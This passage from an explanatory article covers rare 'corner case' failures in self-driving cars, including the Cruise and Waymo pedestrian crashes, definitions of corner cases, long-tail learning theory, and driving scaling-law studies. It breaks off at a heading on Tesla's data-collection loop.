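# Finding and fixing rare failures in self-driving cars and robots with real-world data

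## What corner cases are and why they decide safety

A self-driving car steers and brakes using a computer that interprets data from cameras and other sensors. Engineers mostly train a model to do this interpretation rather than writing the rules by hand. They feed the model a very large number of recorded examples and adjust it until its outputs match the answers that go with the recordings. Many robots that grasp and move objects learn in the same way. Such systems cope well with situations that are common in their recordings, but badly with some that are rare there. A rare situation that the system is likely to handle badly is called a corner case, or edge case.

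### A rider lying in the lane

One corner case is a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the lane. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) uses this example to explain rare failures. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua both work at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology. A crash report from NHTSA, the US federal road-safety agency, describes a real case in which a motorcycle ran into the rear corner of a Waymo robotaxi (a driverless taxi) that was slowing down. The rider fell into the roadway, and a passenger car in the next lane struck the rider and left the scene.

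Suppose a self-driving car had come along that lane instead. Its cameras would record a low shape against the asphalt, and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses, would record a cluster of points barely above the road surface. A perception model would then have to infer what the shape is. If almost everyone in its training data stood, walked or sat upright, the model may depend on detecting a head above a torso above legs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a detector that seems to have this weakness and underrates a visible body when bulky clothing or an object in front covers part of it. The car would brake if the model inferred a person, might roll over the shape if the model inferred something flat and harmless, and would keep its speed if the model reported nothing.

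A real accident shows how one of these stages can fail while another works. According to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian on October 2, 2023 and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. Carrier Management (2024) reports that, in a reconstruction by the engineering firm Exponent, the car registered the first collision and slowed marginally before it hit her. Just before the impact the lidar had only her raised leg in view, according to a passage of the investigation report reprinted by The Autopian, so the software placed her beside the car and classed the impact as a side collision. The car could have stopped on the spot, but it pulled towards the curb and dragged her about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that a left-side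 camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and that the software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked her. Exponent found no fault in the sensors. The error was in how the software interpreted their data.

### How a driving model learns

Training data for a perception model consists of recordings with labels, such as a box that an annotator has drawn around each pedestrian. For a model that decides how to drive, the label is often whatever a human driver did at that moment; engineers call this copying of recorded human actions imitation learning. A formula, the loss, puts a number on the gap between the model's output and the label. Training then looks for the model with the smallest average loss, which Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick (2024), in *Corner cases in machine learning processes*, write as

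$$R_{\text{emp}}(h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} l\big(h(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is one recording, $y_i$ its label, $h(x_i)$ the model's output and $l$ the loss on that example. Every example carries the same weight.

When a model learns by imitation, the loss penalises it for choosing differently from the recorded driver, even if both choices are safe, such as braking for an obstacle or changing lanes to avoid it. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) argues that having more than one safe choice in common scenes obscures what the model could learn from rare ones and makes learning them very slow. A model can also learn the wrong cue. It may learn to stop because the cars around it stop, which fails when it is the first to reach the fallen rider.

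Developers differ on how much of the driving to leave to one model. In a modular system, a perception part lists the objects around the car, a prediction part estimates where they will go, and a planning part chooses a path. An end-to-end model turns sensor data directly into driving actions. Supporters of end-to-end models argue that hand-designed interfaces between parts are brittle and that general methods perform better once they have enough data. Errors are easier to trace in a modular system because engineers can see, for example, that a rider is missing from the list of objects. An early theoretical paper, *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016), also shows cases where end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples. However, the paper comes from a company with a stake in the modular approach, and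 it does not establish how often real driving resembles its chosen cases.

Road works offer a more practical comparison, though only of planners. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 2,201 work-zone scenes from dashcam videos in 17 US cities and tested several planners in simulation, giving them the true positions of all objects. The test was closed-loop, meaning that a planner's actions changed what happened next; an open-loop test would only score a proposed action against the recording. A replay of the human driver's route scored above 90 in every scene. Three learned planners scored between 18 and 33, a planner using hand-written rules scored 53, and a hybrid of the two approaches scored 58. Even the better planners failed to make the lane changes that the cones required. The learned planners had trained on ordinary driving data with little exposure to work zones,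 so their low scores may be due more to missing examples than to learning itself.

### The long tail

Work zones and fallen riders belong to the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together make up a significant share of what a vehicle or robot encounters. A scenario class is a group of situations that share a describable feature, such as a rider lying in the lane.

Situations that are rare for one driver can be daily events for a robotaxi operator, as some made-up round figures show. If each of 1,000 scenario classes turns up once in 100 million miles, someone who drives 11,000 miles a year would wait about 9,000 years for any particular one. Together, the classes turn up once in 100,000 miles, which 1,000 robotaxis cover in a day at 100 miles each. The operator's cars would therefore meet one of these situations every day, and a particular one, such as a fallen rider,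 about once in three years. A larger fleet, meaning all the vehicles or robots in use from which one developer can collect data, shortens the wait. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) reports daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. If each drove 30 miles a day, those vehicles would pass two or three fallen riders daily.

Rare failures are harder to fix when the risk is spread across many kinds of them. Koopman (2018), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, compared two imaginary vehicles that both average 1 million miles between unsafe surprises. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals only about 1% of them, and fixing those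 raises the average to just 1.01 million miles between surprises. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that any simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing could be ineffective when risk is spread this thinly.

Nobody has shown whether surprises on real roads have a heavy tail, and Koopman himself put a question mark after the heavy tail on his slide. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are more hopeful. They think that the tail, though huge, can be listed once software can name scenario classes, so that one repair covers many surprises. Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise may shrink to a manageable number, but only if a correction for one fallen rider also works for riders in other clothes, on other roads and at night.

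Developers can also reduce the number of rare cases a system must handle alone. They can restrict it to certain roads, weather, speeds and hours (its operational design domain), and many robotaxi companies add remote assistance, in which staff help from a distance when a vehicle's software signals uncertainty. Neither measure helps much with the rider, who can fall on any permitted road, because the model may fail to detect the rider without signaling any uncertainty.

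### What a low average hides

Suppose a test contains a million scenes and the model errs in 1,000 of them, an error rate of 0.1%. Only one scene shows a fallen rider. The model fails on it and would fail on any other fallen rider. Fixing this failure completely would lower the error rate from 0.1000% to 0.0999%. A slight improvement in reading lane markings that removes ten errors would lower it ten times as much. Training that minimises the average error therefore gives little weight to fallen riders.

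The same point in symbols: if scenario class $s$ makes up a share $p_s$ of the data and the model's average loss within that class is $L_s$, the overall average is

$$\bar L=\sum_s p_s L_s$$

If $p_s$ is one in a million, $L_s$ can be as high as possible without visibly changing $\bar L$. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that the average time between failures may also look acceptable. They propose judging a model instead by its worst class, the one with the largest $L_s$.

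Engineers look for the worst scenario class rather than the worst single example because large collections contain mislabelled images and one-off frames, and training a model to fit these makes it worse. Averaging within a class filters them out and leaves the failures that recur across many variations of the same scenario.

A rare failure can add little to the average loss and still do serious harm, because the usual loss gives a missed rider and a misread lane marking the same weight. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots in reverse, because a sample of tickets will probably contain no jackpots even though they matter most. The shares $p_s$ also change when a company expands. A failure on fallen riders that is negligible in one city may become frequent in another where half the traffic is motorcycles.

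Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found roughly 65% fewer crashes for Waymo's robotaxis than for human drivers. Yet Waymo has had to issue recalls over specific recurring situations, such as flooded streets.

### Two ways to define a corner case

Researchers disagree about what makes a situation a corner case. The older approach is to classify situations by what is odd about the scene. Heidecker and colleagues restate an earlier classification of this kind, with levels that range from a broken sensor to strange behaviour over time. The levels give engineers a checklist, but where a case belongs depends on who is classifying it. The fallen rider could count as an unfamiliar object, as a familiar one in the wrong place, or, if the recording includes the fall, as an unexpected movement.

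Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, start from the training data instead. For them a new recording $x$ with label $y$ is a corner case if the training data has almost no density there:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y)\approx 0$$

Corner cases can be semantic, where something new appears in part of an otherwise familiar image, or co-variate, where the whole input looks different although its contents are familiar. Most of the older levels fit one of these kinds.

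| Level in the scene classification | Example | Kind according to Schmidt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: the sensor is faulty | Dead pixel | Co-variate |
| Physical: surroundings disturb the sensor | Overexposed image | Co-variate |
| Domain: a different place or environment | US roads for a model that learned in Germany | Co-variate |
| Object: something unknown | Garbage on the street | Semantic |
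| Scene: known things in odd places or numbers | People on billboards | Semantic, if the model is sensitive to location |
| Scenario: odd behaviour over time | A car that weaves along the road | Covered only in part |

Under the coverage definition, whether something is a corner case depends on the model and its data. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, but Schmidt and colleagues point out that some commercial self-driving systems work only in traffic jams. A jam is therefore not a corner case for those systems, and snow stops being one once engineers have added enough of it to the training set. Software can also estimate density without a list of odd scenes. Schmidt and colleagues took a model trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images without bad weather, and tested how well a detector could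 pick out images from elsewhere. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation, the detector scored 99.8 for Indian roads. For artificial fog, the score rose from 68 in light fog, which hardly affected the model's reading of the scene, to 98.5 in dense fog, which clearly impaired it.

That is encouraging, but the detector also scored 99.9 on images Audi recorded in Germany, which the researchers had included as a minor change of setting. A high score means that an image differs from the training data, but the difference may not be dangerous.

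The more serious gap is the reverse case, in which a dangerous scene looks ordinary. On January 23, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* reports that the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Parked SUVs, schools and children are all common in city driving data, so a density estimate might well find nothing unusual in the images. But the child is hidden until very late, and a careful driver slows down before anyone is visible. Koopman made a similar point about the Cruise accident in Axios' *Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans* (2023), saying that a reasonable driver who sees something bad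 happening on the road slows down as a precaution. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave scenes that require such foresight to future work.

Heidecker and colleagues define a corner case as one where the model's expected loss, weighted by how much the case matters for the task, exceeds a threshold. This definition can include a familiar but dangerous street if the model handles it badly. However, someone has to choose the weights and the threshold.

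### From failure to fix

Developers start by collecting recordings from vehicles. A trigger, which is a rule or small model on the vehicle, decides which moments to save and upload. These include takeovers, when a human takes control (official reports call these disengagements), and mismatches in shadow mode, where a model runs without driving and developers compare its output with what happened. Developers then search the stored recordings for more examples of the same scenario class, a step they call mining. They often do this with a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text and can describe a scene. They then correct the driving model, test it, release it and monitor it on the road. Mobileye puts this work at the centre of its plans because it considers more data necessary but insufficient. Tesla gathers rare scenes from its customers' cars. The data company iMerit, quoted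 in Tech Brew (2026), says vehicles need explicit training for the obscure events that people handle without preparation.

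## How much more data reduces rare failures

Developers who want a car to handle a fallen rider can collect more driving data of every kind, collect more examples of fallen riders, or start from a model that can already recognize a person lying on a road to some extent. Each approach has defenders with a large stake in it.

Language models follow scaling laws, meaning that their loss falls along a predictable curve as training text, model size and computing power increase. Supporters of scaling up expect driving models to improve in the same way. Driving more miles captures rare scenes along with routine ones, so nobody has to decide in advance which rare scenes matter. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study, gives better performance on long-tail scenarios as a reason to scale up training data.

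Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that scale is necessary but think that scale alone reduces rare dangers far too slowly. They propose finding the classes of scenarios where a model fails, then giving those classes a much larger share of the training. Their company, Mobileye, has built a search tool called Meteor to do this, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

NVIDIA, which supplies chips and software to carmakers, gives a third answer. In *What are the best platforms for training a self-driving model*, it argues that a model needs to reason about cause and effect when a situation falls outside its training. For example, a human driver who has never seen an airplane on a road still knows to stop for one.

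The three positions overlap in practice. Waymo filtered its recordings for interesting scenes, and NVIDIA recommends simulation alongside reasoning. Their proponents disagree about which approach improves safety most for a given amount of effort.

### Why rare examples are slow to learn

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua published the mathematical core of Mobileye's argument in May 2026. It concerns stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. At each step, the training program takes one example, computes the loss, and slightly changes the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

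In their simplified setting, nine out of ten examples belong to one common type that has two equally correct labels. For example, a driver behind a stopped van may wait or go around it, and the recording shows whichever the driver did. The remaining tenth consists of a great many rare examples, each with a single correct label. To learn a rare example, the network's weights have to move far enough in one direction specific to that example.

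Suppose a rare example makes up a share $p$ of the data and training runs for $T$ steps. The example comes up about $pT$ times and pushes the weights the same way each time, so the useful movement, or signal, grows as $pT$. The common examples push the weights too. Even after the network has learned that waiting and going around are equally likely, each new recording shows only one of them and pulls the weights towards it. These pulls cancel on average but leave a remainder, just as a million coin tosses typically leave a gap of up to 1,000 or so between heads and tails. The remainder grows as $\sqrt{T}$. If the inputs have $d$ dimensions, only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of each pull lies along the direction that the rare example needs, so the noise is about $\sqrt{T/d}$. The ratio of the two is

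$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\approx\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}}=p\sqrt{Td}$$

The network learns the example reliably only once this ratio reaches about 1, which requires

$$T\gtrsim\frac{1}{d\,p^{2}}$$

With $d=1{,}000$, the requirement looks like this:

| Share of training data, $p$ | Steps needed, $T$ | Times the example appears in those steps |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | $10^{7}$ | 100 |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{9}$ | 1,000 |
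| $10^{-7}$ | $10^{11}$ | 10,000 |

An example that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many steps. The last column shows that the network also needs ten times as many exposures to it, because more noise builds up between them.

This is why raising a case's share helps so much. If engineers raise a case from its natural share of $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$ of the training set, the number of steps needed falls from $10^{11}$ to $10^{7}$, and the number of examples needed falls from 10,000 to 100. Engineers still have to find those 100 examples, which would take about six weeks if Mobileye's 8 million vehicles passed two or three fallen riders a day, as they might. Few developers have that many vehicles.

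To get from one example to the whole tail, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua rank the rare examples by frequency and assume a Zipf distribution, in which frequency falls as a power of the rank:

$$p_i\propto i^{-\beta},\qquad \beta>1$$

The smaller $\beta$ is, the heavier the tail. Once the network has learned everything up to rank $i$, the remaining error $\varepsilon$ is the combined share of all later examples, which is proportional to $i^{1-\beta}$. The rarest example learned so far then has a share proportional to $\varepsilon^{\beta/(\beta-1)}$. Putting that into the requirement for $T$ gives

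$$\varepsilon\propto T^{-(\beta-1)/(2\beta)}$$

For $\beta=2$, the error falls as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. For $\beta=1.25$, the error falls as $T^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as much.

### What the derivation assumes

The construction makes rare examples harder than they probably are on a road. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow any label for each rare example and suggest drawing the labels independently at random, so learning one example teaches the network nothing about another, whatever the training method. The targeted approach depends on knowledge carrying over from one fallen rider to the next, which the construction rules out. A rare example in the construction is also the same input every time, so 100 copies would be as good as 100 fresh recordings, though nobody would expect 100 copies of one real photograph to be that useful.

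*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) makes the more favorable assumption that each example contains a few features from a large set, as a photograph contains a few objects. Some features are much rarer than others, and the test cases are rare combinations that never occurred in training. Under these assumptions, a model can get a new scene right if it has learned the individual features.

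The derivation also depends on common examples disturbing the units that recognise rare examples for all $T$ steps, which is not shown. In the finished network that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe, those units switch off whenever a common example comes in, so the example doesn't change them. Common examples can disturb them only earlier in training, while they still respond to everything.

A heavy tail slows learning even without noise. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) assumes only that a model cannot learn a pattern absent from its training data. For the same Zipf tail, it derives an error that falls as $D^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$, where $D$ is the number of examples. This exponent is twice Mobileye's because in Mobileye's version, the model needs more examples of a pattern the rarer it is. Requiring a fixed number of examples of each pattern, such as 50 instead of one, would not change the exponent.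 For the heavy tail with $\beta=1.25$, a hundredfold cut in error would take $10^{10}$ times the data without noise and $10^{20}$ times with it.

Rare mistakes can also matter more than their frequency suggests. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) models a feature's frequency separately from the error caused by not knowing it. If the frequency falls with the feature's rank $r$ as $r^{-\zeta}$, and the error falls as $r^{-\eta}$, the exponent is $(\eta-1)/\zeta$. With $\zeta=\eta=2$, where only frequency counts, the exponent is 0.5. With $\eta=1.25$, where rare features account for more of the total error, it drops to 0.125. Driving is plausibly closer to the second case. The argument for concentrating on rare cases therefore holds without Mobileye's noise term, although the numbers are less extreme.

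### The comparison with language models

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the "Chinchilla" scaling law for language models and put its data exponent below 0.1. They calculate that at an exponent of 0.1, reducing the error a hundredfold takes $10^{20}$ times as much data.

The published law has a larger exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the loss as

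$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. The 1.69 is a floor that no amount of data removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Later fits came out higher still. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published plot and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected data exponent is 0.366. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) obtained 0.353 for a different collection of text.

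| Data exponent | Source | Data needed to cut the reducible loss a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | $10^{20}$ times |
| 0.28 | Hoffmann and colleagues | about $10^{7}$ times |
| 0.353 | *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | about 500,000 times |
| 0.366 | Besiroglu and colleagues | about 300,000 times |

The lower figure may come from ignoring the floor of 1.69, which the loss cannot go below. For a very large model trained on 100 billion tokens, the formula gives a total loss of about 2.03, and more data could remove only 0.34 of that. Doubling the data lowers the total by about 3%, roughly what a power law with an exponent of 0.05 would give. But that power law cannot hold for a hundredfold reduction, because the loss would have to fall far below the floor.

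Mobileye's formula agrees with measurement better than its text suggests. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare a tail with $\beta=2$ to natural language. For that tail, the formula predicts an exponent of 0.25, close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured. The exponent of 0.1 requires a much heavier tail, with $\beta=1.25$. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give no measurement of $\beta$ for driving, so the $10^{20}$ figure has little support.

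Even with the corrected figure, collecting ten million times the data in Waymo's study would take 8 million cars about 1,500 years if each drove an hour a day. The estimate is only an analogy, since average loss on text and failures involving fallen riders are different quantities. Measurements on driving models are a better guide.

### What driving studies have measured

Waymo's study used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million weights. Each model used the road layout, the traffic lights and the past five seconds of nearby road users' movements to predict how eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds. Loss fell steadily as the researchers used more computing power. The best use of ten times as much computing power was to train a model with about 4.3 times as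 many weights on 2.8 times as many examples.

At the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most recordings show dull behaviour such as driving straight, so a model needs many recordings to learn less common behaviour. That would be consistent with a long tail of rare behaviour, but they did not test the explanation.

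The study also included a closed-loop test. After a little extra training to follow a route, the models drove through 30-second simulated scenes chosen for being varied and interesting, and they failed less often as computing power grew. This is better evidence than a lower loss on recordings. However, a scene counted as a failure if the car collided, got much further than the human driver had, or fell well short of that distance. The last two conditions measure resemblance to the human driver, which the training already rewards, and the published curve combines all three. The study also doesn't establish how far the improvement continues. The loss curve flattens towards a floor, which may reflect real unpredictability in traffic or just the limited data and simplified inputs.

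The models in this study started from objects that other software had already detected. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA tested the harder task of going straight from camera images to a path. They trained the same small model on datasets ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours, each twice the size of the one before, and tested it in places it had not seen in training. They measured the distance between the model's predicted position after three seconds and the human driver's actual position.

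The model was already close to its error floor, so more data would help only a little, even though the error above the floor fell with an exponent of about 0.4. Naumann and colleagues estimate that reducing the error at 8,192 hours by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, by 3% about 29,000 more and by 5% about 273,000 more. On their fitted curve, even unlimited data would reduce it by less than 7%. When they checked such forecasts against datasets they already had, most were too optimistic. One forecast was 4,793 hours for an error that had taken 8,192 hours to reach.

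However, this floor is specific to the small model, and a larger model's error fell below it. With an image network about twice the size, the larger model needed about 3,000 hours of data to match the small model's results with 8,192. For lane changes, it needed only 1,815 hours. A team whose error stops falling may therefore need a larger model before it needs more recordings.

Lane changes made up 3% of the data and lane keeping almost 92%. The small model improved more slowly on lane changes, with an exponent of 0.35 against 0.41, and at 8,192 hours its average error was 1.54 metres for lane changes and 0.88 for lane keeping. This is consistent with slower improvement on uncommon manoeuvres, but lane changes are also harder to predict. They are also much more common than corner cases.

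In simulation the gains stopped much earlier. Naumann and colleagues tested their models on two quiet highway routes where the main task was to stay in the lane. The average distance before a car left the road increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around 1 kilometre. Neither a larger planning component nor training images altered to look more like the simulator's helped. One likely cause is that small steering errors take the car to positions that human drivers rarely get into, so recordings of ordinary driving contain few examples of how to recover, and more such recordings add little.

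A third study, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), found similar results using about 4 million short driving demonstrations, or 30,000 hours, collected with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. On recordings, the error fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.188, so halving it would take about 40 times the data. In simulation, the safety score rose quickly at first, but its growth slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The researchers suggest that matching recorded trajectories more closely eventually stops affecting safety in most scenes, and that further gains may depend more on which scenes the data contains.

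| Study | Training data | Result on recordings | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | Loss falls with computing power towards a floor | Failures keep falling |
| Naumann and colleagues | 16 to 8,192 hours | Error above the floor falls with exponent 0.4 | No gain beyond 256 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues | Up to about 30,000 hours | Error falls with exponent 0.188 | Safety gains slow from 200,000 demonstrations |

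Waymo's result is the exception, and the studies differ in too many ways to say why. Waymo had far more data, and its models were given clean object positions and did not have to interpret simulated camera images. Baniodeh and colleagues credit their simple model design and changing only the scale. Both may have contributed, but the NVIDIA model was also simple.

All three curves are averages over mostly ordinary driving. If a fallen rider turns up once in 100 million miles, Waymo's 5.6 million miles probably contain none, and its curve would look the same whether or not the models could handle one. Two papers look for ways to break the average down. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) follows prediction and planning separately as the dataset grows. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning* (2026) scores patterns of scene and movement by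 how rarely they occur in a large collection of web videos and how badly a given model plans in them. To learn how more data affects rare failures, researchers would have to plot error against dataset size for only the rare, difficult scenes.

### Adding only the rare cases

Zheng and colleagues did something close to this. They sorted their data into 23 types of scene and picked two on which the model did poorly, one involving lane changes and the other joining a highway from a side road. Then they included more examples of those two types while keeping the total near 2 million demonstrations.

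| Scene type | Examples in training | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a highway | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

Adding about 17,000 lane-change examples, less than 1% of the dataset, cut the error on lane changes by a third. If that error had fallen only at the overall rate, with an exponent of 0.188, the same gain would have required growing the whole dataset to more than eight times its size, or adding about 15 million demonstrations. Adding fewer than 2,000 examples of joining a highway cut the error on that maneuver by about a quarter.

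This is the most direct support for Mobileye's position in any of the driving studies, and it comes from a group with no link to Mobileye. It does not confirm the $1/p^2$ rule, because the errors fell gradually, roughly following a power law with exponent 0.2 to 0.27 in the number of targeted examples, whereas the derivation describes examples that go from unlearned to learned. The test also used only recordings, and in the same study, results on recordings tracked safety in simulation only loosely. The total number of examples stayed fixed, so adding examples of two types meant removing others, and Zheng and colleagues do not report how this affected the remaining 21 types.

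The two types are also not especially rare. Even the rarer one started with 643 examples, while a developer may have only a few examples of fallen riders, or none. Concentration only helps with cases that someone has already identified and collected, so the argument for general knowledge is strongest for cases that nobody has thought of.

### Knowledge that carries over to unseen cases

Some skill carries over to scene types missing from the training data, even without any special design. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues removed two scene types from training: steering around an obstacle at highway speed and waiting to make a turn. They filtered the test scenes so that none also fit a type in the training set. A model trained on 50,000 demonstrations did clearly worse on the missing types than on similar types it had trained on. With 2 million demonstrations, the gap was much smaller,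 and the model even did better on highway obstacles than on some types it had trained on.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model combined two skills it had learned separately: driving fast and edging around obstacles at low speed. This contradicts the assumption that rare examples are independent. It also gives some support to collecting more data of every kind, since the skills carried over only as the general dataset grew. But the evidence covers only two types of rare example, both made of familiar parts, and again comes only from recordings. A person lying flat in a lane may be harder to break down into familiar parts. A model could combine "person" with "object on the road", or "flat" with "safe to drive over".

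Waymo found that learning can also carry over from other road users to its own car. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of other road users, then had them predict the movements of the Waymo car itself. The models did reasonably well, and ten miles of data on others were as useful as two or three miles of the car's own driving. A developer can therefore learn something from how nearby drivers react to a hazard, even if its own car never has to. The researchers caution that Waymo's cars collected all of this data, so footage from other sources may be less useful.

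NVIDIA wants to use knowledge from outside driving. Its Alpamayo models are vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce driving actions as well as words. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) aims to link reasoning with action prediction in rare driving situations, and describes automatic and human pipelines for labeling the reasoning. The labels, called Chain-of-Causation traces, explain in words why a recorded driver acted as they did. According to NVIDIA, the later Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion weights and comes with a dataset of 80,000 hours of video and 3 million traces, or about one for every minute and a half of driving.

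Such traces could keep a model from learning the wrong cue, such as stopping only because other cars do. A trace that gives the fallen rider as the reason for braking provides the model with more information from the same few seconds. By Mobileye's own reasoning, this should speed up learning. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list foundation models (large models with broad prior training) among the existing ways to improve the signal-to-noise ratio.

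Reasoning might also help when nothing in the scene looks unusual. On a street like the one in Santa Monica where a Waymo car struck a child, a model that had learned how children behave could slow down before anyone came into view, even if its driving data contained no such accident.

Reasoning starts from what the model has perceived, so a model that failed to classify a pedestrian's legs, as Cruise's software did, would plan a sensible response to a scene that differs from the real one. A reasoning model may also write a correct explanation and then drive in a way that contradicts it, because the explanation and the driving path are separate outputs that training has to make consistent.

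NVIDIA's product page cites no test results for its claims about rare situations. To show that the reasoning itself helps, a test has to compare two models of the same size trained on the same recordings, one with the reasoning traces and one without, as they drive in simulation through classes of scenarios that neither has seen. Such scenarios are hard to find because of the models' broad prior training. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen photographs of fallen motorcyclists, so that scene may be familiar even if it is missing from the driving data. This familiarity is useful to a carmaker, but success on such a scene is weak evidence that the model could handle one absent from all its training data.

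## Collecting rare cases from vehicles in use

In the Li Auto study, a few thousand extra examples of a weak scene type cut the error on it, but a developer has to find such examples first. Most of them will come from vehicles already on the road, which record far more than anyone can store. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* summarizes a 2021 talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, who described a training set of one million ten-second clips. The set filled 1.5 petabytes, or about 1.5 gigabytes a clip. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would produce 360 million such clips, or 540 petabytes, every day. Even compressed a hundredfold, each day's clips would take up more than three times as much space as Tesla's whole training set.

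The vehicle therefore has to discard nearly all its sensor data. Its computer typically holds the latest data in temporary memory and keeps overwriting it. When a trigger fires, the computer saves the data from the seconds before and after and uploads it later, as far as the law and the owner's consent allow.

### What makes a vehicle save a clip

Engineers use several kinds of trigger because each can miss a case such as the fallen rider.

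| Trigger | What sets it off | How it could miss a fallen rider |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | The human brakes, steers or switches the system off | The human is looking elsewhere |
| Hard braking | The car slows more sharply than a set limit | Nobody brakes, or the driver steers around the rider |
| Sensor disagreement | Lidar points show an object where the camera software reports empty road | The car has only cameras |
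| Model uncertainty | The model gives several answers similar probabilities | The model is confident that the rider is debris |
| Shadow-mode disagreement | The model's plan or prediction differs from what happened | The model and the driver make the same mistake |
| Engineers' request | A small model on the car detects one kind of scene | Nobody has asked for fallen riders |

Takeovers and hard braking are very easy to detect because the car already measures its pedals, steering and speed. Hard braking is also a useful signal when a human is driving without assistance, so even a car that never drives itself can record a case such as its driver stopping for a fallen rider. But neither signal shows what the problem was, or whether there was one, since people also take over to park or to change their route.

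Uncertainty triggers use the model's own probabilities. If the model gives each possible answer $k$ a probability $q_k$, a common measure of its uncertainty is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_k q_k\log_2 q_k$$

Suppose the model gives a low shape on the asphalt a 50% chance of being a person and a 50% chance of being debris. Then $H$ is 1 bit, the maximum for two answers, and a trigger with a 0.5-bit threshold fires. If the model gives debris a 99% chance, $H$ is only 0.08 bits and the car saves no data, even if the shape is a person.

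In shadow mode, say the model plans a path $\hat{x}_t$ for the next few seconds, and the human then drives the path $x_t$. The software can save the clip if the two are ever further apart than some limit $\delta$:

$$\max_t \lVert \hat{x}_t-x_t\rVert>\delta$$

The gap between the human's driving and the model's plan is large when the human steers around the rider and the model plans to go straight on. It is also large when the human overtakes a stopped van and the model plans to wait, although both of those choices are safe. Predictions about other road users are easier to check because the car can observe what they do next. If the model predicts that a neighbouring car will stay in its lane and the car cuts in two seconds later, the prediction was wrong. Because shadow mode is an open-loop test, it can show that the model was heading for the rider, but not whether the model would have corrected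 its course a moment later.

Engineers request particular scenes when they know their data lacks them. Roboflow (2020), a company that sells computer-vision tools, recounts a talk in which Karpathy went through the stop signs that Tesla's cars had encountered. Some were partly hidden or oddly mounted, and others applied only at certain times, such as those on school buses or held by road workers. Tesla was then receiving millions of images a day, and its engineers put as much effort into choosing test images as into choosing training images.

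### Tesla's loop in 2021

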